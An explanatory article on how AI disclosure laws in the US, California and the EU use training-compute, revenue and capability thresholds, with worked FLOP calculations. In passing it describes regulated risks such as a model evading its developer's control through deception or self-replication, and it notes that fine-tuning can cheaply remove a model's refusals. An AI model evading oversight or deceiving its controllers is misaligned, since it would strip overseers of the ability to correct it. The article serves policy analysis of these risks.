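# Compute, revenue and capability triggers for AI disclosure laws

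## What a disclosure trigger is and how training compute is counted

A disclosure trigger is a legal test, applied to an AI developer or one of its models, that determines whether the developer must give information to a regulator or the public. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first one in the United States. The European Union followed with its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. These measures concern foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. Most foundation models are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, so each law needs a way to identify the few whose developers must report.

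That line is hard to draw because a regulator wants to hear from the developers of dangerous models, but the evidence of danger sits with those developers and often does not exist until somebody has tested the finished model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that only evaluations can settle whether a model poses a risk, which leaves open the question of which models to evaluate. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude that a first filter must use something that can be measured easily and early in a model's life. In their view, that ruled out risk estimates and capability tests, at least in 2024, and the number of users for any model not yet released.

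Legislators have used three kinds of trigger. A compute trigger applies when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model exceeds a fixed threshold. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 operations and call a model above it a frontier model, while the European Union presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. The same three states also use a revenue trigger, reserving their heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, as shown by tests or judged by an official. It can take the form of a designation, an official decision that the law covers a particular model or developer regardless of its compute or revenue.

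A developer can work out the compute of a planned training run from the model's design and the size of the data set before training starts, and it can find last year's revenue in its accounts. Capability is harder to measure. Tests need a finished or nearly finished model, the results depend on how much effort the testers put in, and an outsider usually needs the developer's cooperation to repeat them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, directs the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, considering whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the determination is, and whether anyone else can verify it. Capability tests do worst on all three criteria, but they are the only type of trigger that measures what the legislators were worried about.

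Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A coverage gap is a dangerous model or developer that the trigger misses, and needless coverage is a harmless model whose developer has to file anyway. With a single measure, reducing one error increases the other. Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few, and that the risk from a given amount of compute is too uncertain for anyone to calculate the right threshold. Combining measures shifts the balance. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that meet two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, which shrinks the covered group. In Europe, officials can also designate models below the 10^25 threshold, which enlarges the group.

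How much harm each error does depends on the duty the trigger imposes. Heim and Koessler would attach cheap and provisional requirements to crude measures, and keep expensive ones for measures that track risk more closely. Disclosure is a relatively cheap requirement. A needless report takes some staff time, while a missing one can leave a government without warning of a dangerous capability, which seems to favor a broad trigger. California's legislators leaned toward a narrower one, writing in their findings that the law should follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

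### What a covered developer owes

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and finds that all of them call for a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of the model's risks, and measures to reduce those risks. Many also call for incident reports. In California, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it secures its unreleased models, and must review the framework every year. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that gives the intended uses and restrictions and summarises its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable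 authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send that office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue owe part of this list. They must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, without the risk assessments, and they need no framework. (CSIS describes the act as covering only developers above the revenue line, but the text of the statute is clear on this.)

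The duties revolve around catastrophic risk. For the California Legislature the term means a material risk, of a kind that a developer could foresee, that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage to property. The way in which a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or releases its model must contribute materially to that harm. The incident has to come about by one of these routes:

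- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form outside a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in share value does not count as damage. According to CSIS, American bills started with a threshold of 100 deaths before California settled on 50, and New York, Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill then adopted the lower figure. The European Union covers more kinds of harm, including disruption of infrastructure,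 violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment.

The main chapter of California's act ties catastrophic risk to an incident involving a "frontier model". Read literally, this means that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk, whatever it does, because it falls below the compute threshold. The act's whistleblower chapter lists the same harms and the same ways they could arise, but uses the term "foundation model", which has no compute threshold. Identifying the dangerous models that a trigger misses requires this broader definition, applied to developers of every size, because a definition limited to the models and developers already covered would rule out any gap in coverage.

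### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. California also counts whole-number operations. The total is easy to confuse with speed, and CSIS, for example, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. One such chip would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

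For language models there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments into which software splits the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. In the backward pass, one calculation carries the prediction error back from layer to layer, and another works out how to correct each parameter. Each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4N,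 for a total of 6N operations per token.

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but send each token through only a few of them. N excludes the parameters not used for a given token, so a model's advertised size can be many times larger than N.

Training a model with 49 billion active parameters takes 6 × 49 billion operations, or 2.94 × 10^11, per token. Training therefore reaches 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 340 trillion. Developers have already used data sets of about the smaller size. The annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models works through examples of two small language models, each trained on 36 trillion tokens. A model with 49 billion active parameters can therefore cross the European line on an amount of text known to be feasible,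 while the American line would take more than nine times as much. To reach the American line with only 34 trillion tokens, a developer would need a model with 490 billion active parameters.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out the extra computation that long passages of text require. The omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. They advise a fuller calculation when training consists mostly of very long texts.

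The other way to count starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or an earlier calculation to finish. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format, so at 40 percent utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI's installation in Memphis reached in July 2024, would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster of 16,384, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take almost six months.

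The parameter formula is convenient before training and can assign operations to particular stages, but it requires the model's design and the size of the data set, which companies tend to keep secret. The chip count includes everything that ran on the hardware, and a cloud provider could help confirm it without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the chip count as the main method and the parameter formula as a cross-check. In 23 cases where developers had published enough to do both, the results differed on average by a factor of about 1.4. They consider errors of this size tolerable because legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, and the European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. But the choice of method could still determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, a model might come out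 below it at 8 × 10^25 on one count and above it at 1.1 × 10^26 on the other.

### What the formula leaves out

There is much less agreement on what to count than on the arithmetic. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and they note that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a huge and varied dataset. A 6ND estimate of that run leaves out reinforcement learning, generating synthetic data, and all use of the model after training.

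In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Generating the attempts takes about 2N operations per token, and the developer may discard many of them. The amount of compute this adds varies enormously. Erben and colleagues work through an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a single move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training the network on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99 percent of the work. At the other extreme, AllenAI, a research institute, tuned its language model Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. This took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original training, and still raised the model's average test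 score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the legal count should leave out everything after pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, so measuring every tuned version again would be a heavy burden for little gain. That was a fair reading of practice at the time, but a year later Erben and colleagues (Heim among them) wrote that self-play, synthetic data and reasoning at the time of use had blurred the stages of development and weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. The California Legislature chose a cumulative count, which adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. The act gives no method for calculating the total,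 and a lawyer could probably argue either way about whether it includes attempts that the developer discarded.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the 49-billion-parameter model from the earlier example trains on them, generating the tokens takes about 8 × 10^24 operations and training takes about 2.9 × 10^24. The formula therefore leaves out most of the computation. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, generating the same amount of training data takes ten times as many operations. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to generate synthetic data, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote a given text. The European Commission includes it where the data is not publicly accessible, and California's definition does not mention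 it.

None of these definitions counts the compute used to run a model after training, which engineers call inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that the total across all users of a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A developer or user can also use more compute on each answer, by having the model reason at length or by sampling many attempts and keeping the best one. This improves the model's performance without changing its training compute.

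## 2020 to 2023: why compute was chosen and the first reporting order

Despite everything the count leaves out, lawmakers chose training compute because of a regularity that researchers had found in language models a few years earlier. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far those predictions fall from the real text. Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss depends strongly on the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute. It depends only weakly on the model's shape, such as whether the network is deep or wide. Pistillo and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law, which for compute has the form

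L ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 11 percent, whether from 10^22 to 10^23 operations or from 10^25 to 10^26. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to small models, and it very closely matched the final loss of GPT-4, the company's flagship model of 2023.

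Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data is to increase both in about equal proportion as compute grows. Since compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a developer with ten times the compute should train about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens. A developer who divides compute badly gets a worse model from the same number of operations, so inferring a model's ability from its compute assumes a sensible division. Heim and Koessler think this assumption is safe because they expect developers to aim for the best ratio.

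### What scaling laws do not predict

Loss is an average over a large amount of text, and it is a poor guide to performance on any particular task. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of arithmetic in GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Small versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations and kept rising with scale. Other tasks showed similar jumps at different amounts of compute. Heim and Koessler add that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance on some of these recovered as models grew further.

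Some researchers argue that the jumps come from how testers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The model gets steadily better at each digit, but a test that accepts only complete answers shows almost no ability at first and then a sharp rise.

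If that explanation is right, a finer measure could give some warning. Pistillo and colleagues, following earlier work by Anderljung and others, reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Someone would also have to know in advance which finer measure to watch and how it relates to the dangerous act. Scaling laws therefore support ranking models built by similar methods, since the one trained with more compute is probably more capable. But they don't show how many operations it takes before a model can help someone build a weapon, and neither 10^25 nor 10^26 can be derived from them.

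### The case for a first filter

AI companies were open to a compute threshold before any government had one. In May 2023, according to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why governments did not simply regulate capabilities. By the time anyone learns what a model can do, it may already have caused harm or been stolen. Until recently, governments heard about new models when companies announced them or chose to give notice, whereas a compute threshold allows a government to ask questions before training starts.

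Heim and Koessler would use compute only to identify which models need closer scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold notifies the regulator, evaluates the model and assesses its risks. The results determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer can drop any early precautions that prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment, and the European Union requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

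The argument depends most on the claim that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. Heim and Koessler divide this into three links: compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. In a critique published the same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubted that it was good enough for law. The correlation also weakens over time, as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

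Improvements after pre-training cause a related problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the gain were equivalent to a tenfold increase, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26. They answer that developers of larger models can use the same techniques, so smaller models are unlikely to overtake larger ones. That supports using compute to rank models, but a legal threshold is a fixed number, and if every model improves, dangerous abilities will appear in models trained with less compute.

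One possible fix is to count "effective compute", the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now because the figure depends on which performance test regulators choose and when they apply it, and nobody can know it reliably before training.

The claim that compute can be measured in advance is better supported, at least where a cloud provider can confirm the total. Developers that own their data centers have no such outside check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Early measurement works well when developers are honest, but is much less reliable if one is hiding a run.

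Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold spares small firms, because training costs rise with the number of operations. They estimate that training costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments and assuming an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At the same price and 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $125 million. At either cost, university departments and most start-ups would have stayed well below the threshold in 2024.

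This protection shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the price of 10^26 operations would fall by 90% in about seven years. Low cost is also no evidence of low risk. A threshold can safely exempt small firms only if their models are less capable, which depends on the correlation between compute and capability.

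Calling the threshold a first filter answers the objection that it catches harmless models better than the objection that it misses dangerous ones. If it catches a harmless model, the later evaluation can show this and the developer can return to lighter duties. If a dangerous model falls below it, no evaluation follows and the error may remain hidden. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they leave these partly to other rules. Belfield assumes that scaling laws will continue to hold and that oversight can concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. He writes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

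### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the first US reporting order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on October 30, 2023. A president needs a statute to impose reporting duties on private companies, and the order invokes the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days, by January 28, 2024. The stated purpose was to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

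The order defines the models of concern, which it calls "dual-use foundation models", by what they can do. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

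A company could hardly apply that definition to a model it had not yet trained. The order therefore required the Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the order used the first American compute trigger in place of a capability test. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences.

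The order does not explain the choice of 10^26 operations, but the threshold was clearly above the compute used to train existing models. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and Heim and Koessler found no model officially reported above 10^26 as late as July 2024. They think it makes sense to start there because the next generation of models has the abilities that are hardest to predict. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold each year, so a developer at GPT-4's level could expect to reach the threshold in a little over a year.

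Companies had to report before training began, because the duty covered planned activities as well as current ones. They had to tell the government about their work on these models and how they protected the training process from physical and digital attack. They also had to disclose who owned and possessed the model weights (the learned parameters needed to run a copy) and how they protected the weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and describe what they had done to improve safety.

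The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had done on four subjects: making biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to run such tests, but Heim and Koessler expected them to do so because an empty report would look irresponsible. That concern may persuade a well-known laboratory to test, but it is a weaker guarantee than a legal duty.

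### Clusters and foreign customers

Separately, the order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever the cluster was used for. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically reach 10^20 operations per second for training AI. That is about the combined peak speed of the 100,000 H100s in xAI's Memphis installation. The order didn't specify a number format, and chips generally run faster with shorter numbers, so whether a cluster counted could depend on which of a chip's advertised speeds its owner used.

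The two tests did not always cover the same companies. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s, for example, has about a sixth of the capacity set by the cluster test, but could still train a model past 10^26 operations. The developer would then have to report the model but not the cluster. The cluster test was still useful because the government would have learned from it where very large training runs were possible, even if nobody had announced one.

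The order relied on American cloud companies to report on foreign developers. This part rested on the president's emergency powers over malicious cyber activity, and the Secretary had 90 days to propose rules. The rules would require a cloud company to report when a foreign person used its service to train a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks, and to obtain the same information from its foreign resellers. Until the Secretary defined such models, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the order's test for size and networking. A foreign customer could therefore avoid the interim definition by training more slowly on a smaller cluster, or avoid the reporting system altogether by using machines outside the American cloud.

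### Why biology had a lower threshold

Section 4.2 of the order gives no reason for setting the biology threshold a thousand times lower. It was probably because specialised biological models need far less compute than general ones, so the 10^26 threshold would have missed all of them. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI tools for biology generally take about 100 times less compute to train. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which trained for a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips.

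The concern was also partly precautionary, since the threshold came into force before the government had the assessments that might have justified it. In the same order, the president commissioned a National Academies study of how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks. He also asked the Department of Homeland Security to report which types of model might contribute to biological and other weapons.

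Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological tools, because there was little research on scaling laws for these tools and data quality matters much more for them than for general models. They were slightly more favorable to thresholds for large language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, but the evidence there was also thin. They cite an estimate that one model had crossed 10^23 operations by July 2024.

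The argument that compute thresholds spare small developers because training is expensive fails almost completely for the order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much compute would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could pay. If biological tools really need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, an equivalent threshold would have been 10^24, so the order's figure was about ten times stricter. A strict threshold is defensible if the danger is great enough, but this one does not spare small developers.

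The order defined a dual-use foundation model as having tens of billions of parameters and being useful in a wide range of contexts, but its numerical test applied to "any model". A specialised protein model could exceed 10^23 operations without meeting either part of that definition, and the text does not settle which provision prevails. The order also applied the higher threshold to general models trained on a good deal of biological data, as long as their data was not primarily biological.

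Chemistry had no threshold of its own. Pistillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. The biology threshold would not cover a program like this, however much compute was used to train it, unless it was trained primarily on biological sequences.

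### The Commerce Department's proposals and the revocation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out to turn the order into regulations. On January 29, 2024, it proposed a rule for cloud companies but left the exact technical criteria open, saying they might include the compute used for pre-training. On September 11, 2024, it proposed a second rule that would require quarterly reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest clusters. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these reports would have followed the order closely, covering current and planned development, red-team test results, and the measures taken to meet safety objectives.

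President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and a little under 15 months after Biden signed it. Sources disagree about which document revoked it. Ansari names Executive Order 14179. Pistillo and colleagues cite section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, and the Congressional Research Service also names 14148 in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The dates support 14148, because Trump did not sign 14179 until January 23. The confusion probably arose because 14179 directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The review included the two proposed rules.

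It is unclear how much companies had reported by then. The interim thresholds did not depend on the September proposal, so a developer planning a run above 10^26 operations in 2024 could have had to report it even without a final rule. Ansari says the order showed that governments can administer compute-based reporting and that cloud companies can take part in it, but gives no example of a report that a company filed. The existence of a requirement is weak evidence for either claim, and Ansari acknowledges that nobody had tested whether such reports would be accurate or complete if a developer was determined to evade the requirement.

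## 2023 to 2026: the European presumption at 10^25 and the power to designate

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, almost six months before President Trump revoked Biden's order. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Like the American order, the Act defines the models of concern by what they can do and uses the number of operations in training as a proxy. Unlike the order, it allows a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations to argue that the model does not belong in the category, and it allows the Commission to add a model below that threshold.

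### Capability as the test, compute as the presumption

Under the European Commission's text of Article 51, a general-purpose model becomes a "model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. A later paragraph introduces compute, presuming high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

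The presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must treat its model as covered until it persuades the Commission otherwise. Without the presumption, the Commission would have to show that each large model was highly capable before its developer had any obligations. The Act calls the developer a "provider", a term that covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

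The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission explains in its July 2025 guidelines that this level will rise as models improve. The guidelines do not bind providers, but they describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. A rising threshold is odd for a law about catastrophes, because a model that can help someone build a weapon today can still do so in three years, when better models exist and it no longer counts as one of the most advanced.

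There is also some disagreement about whether high capability is enough for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the European market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to exhibit systemic risk in this sense. The Commission's view is that the two normally go together, but it accepts that there may be exceptions.

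The figure of 10^25 dates from the 2023 negotiations over the Act. Neither Article 51 nor the Commission's guidelines explain how it was derived. It was probably set to fall just below the compute used for the strongest model of that year. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used twice that much compute, so the European threshold covered the existing generation of models, while the one in Biden's order would apply only to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used nearly four times the European threshold. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German trade press, reports that the Commission puts models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class in the same range, although their makers have not published exact figures.

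### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing capacity before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total at that stage and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep tracking the total during and after training, because the Commission treats everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

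Article 52 lets a provider argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The guidelines make this difficult by putting the burden of proof on the provider, which must submit actual or forecast benchmark results and arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Safeguards such as filters or monitoring don't exempt a model because, in the Commission's view, a risk that needs continuous mitigation still exists.

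Sending arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still designate the model later on other grounds.

In practice, a company rebuts the presumption mainly by showing that its model is well behind the leaders, which is awkward to put in writing about a product it is selling. Rebuttal should get easier over time, because the 10^25 threshold stays fixed while the "most advanced models" improve. More and more models will exceed the threshold without matching the most advanced models' capabilities, for which the threshold is a proxy. The Commission will then either receive more rebuttals or raise the threshold.

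### Which models are general-purpose, and which operations count

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, and the Act gives no simple way to recognise one. The Commission therefore uses a second, much lower compute threshold. It will generally regard a model as general-purpose if the model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

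Unlike 10^25, this figure comes with a derivation. A recital of the Act (one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles) describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as sufficiently general. The Commission therefore estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The largest model used the least compute because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while the smallest was trained on 36 trillion and used nearly twice as much compute. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the Commission's draft set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its original examples were academic research models that the Act was not meant to cover.

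The 10^23 threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while a model trained with fewer than 10^23 is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, but they do not have to assess or reduce catastrophic risks.

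The two thresholds use different counts. For 10^23, a provider adds up only the operations that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. For 10^25, it must include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers fine-tuning, the training of any existing weights that the provider built on, and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the provider threw away. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission lets providers leave out:

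- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the staff learned anything;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, as in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

The Commission's counting rules can greatly change a model's total. In the earlier example, where one model wrote the training text for a new, smaller one, writing the text took 8 × 10^24 operations and training took 2.9 × 10^24. Both count, so the new model's total is 1.09 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer had generated ten times as much text and kept only a tenth of it, the total would be 8.3 × 10^25. If it published the synthetic text, the total would drop to 2.9 × 10^24 and it would not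 have to notify the Commission. Users couldn't tell the models in these last two cases apart if the training text were the same.

The Commission accepts a 30 percent error in estimates. In the first case above, an honest estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 would be within that margin of the true figure but below the threshold.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often further train models built by others. The Commission did not want all of them to become providers, so a company becomes one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more operations in a larger model.

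A company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would become a provider if it used more than a third of that amount, or 1.27 × 10^25 operations. At 6 × 405 billion operations per token, it would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, which would cost around $9 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices. The law would then also presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. AllenAI used roughly one 25,000th of the compute needed to reach that threshold when it tuned the same model into Tülu 405B.

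If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not, a third of the relevant threshold in each case. If the developer of a model the size of Meta's kept the figure secret and the modifier could not estimate it, the modifier's limit would fall by about three quarters.

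The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations does not have to notify the Commission. If another company modifies that model using a further 3 × 10^24, it becomes a provider because it has added more than a third of the original compute. The original compute counts toward its total of 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. If the company instead adds 2.5 × 10^24, the modified model totals 1.05 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold, but the company is not a provider because it has added less than a third. On a literal reading, nobody has to tell the Commission about this modified model. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since one third is only an indicator, but it would first have to find out about the model.

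The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". For catastrophic risk, the more troubling modifications are probably those that need little compute. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, for example, may need very little, and it changes the risk a great deal without making the model larger or more general.

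### Designation below the threshold

Under Article 52 of the Act, the Commission may also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Article 90 gives the panel the power to send these alerts, but only the Commission can designate a model.

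The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, and the European Commission's text of Recital 111 gives the main examples:

- the quality or size of the training data set;
- the number of business users and end users;
- the kinds of input the model takes and output it produces;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it has access to.

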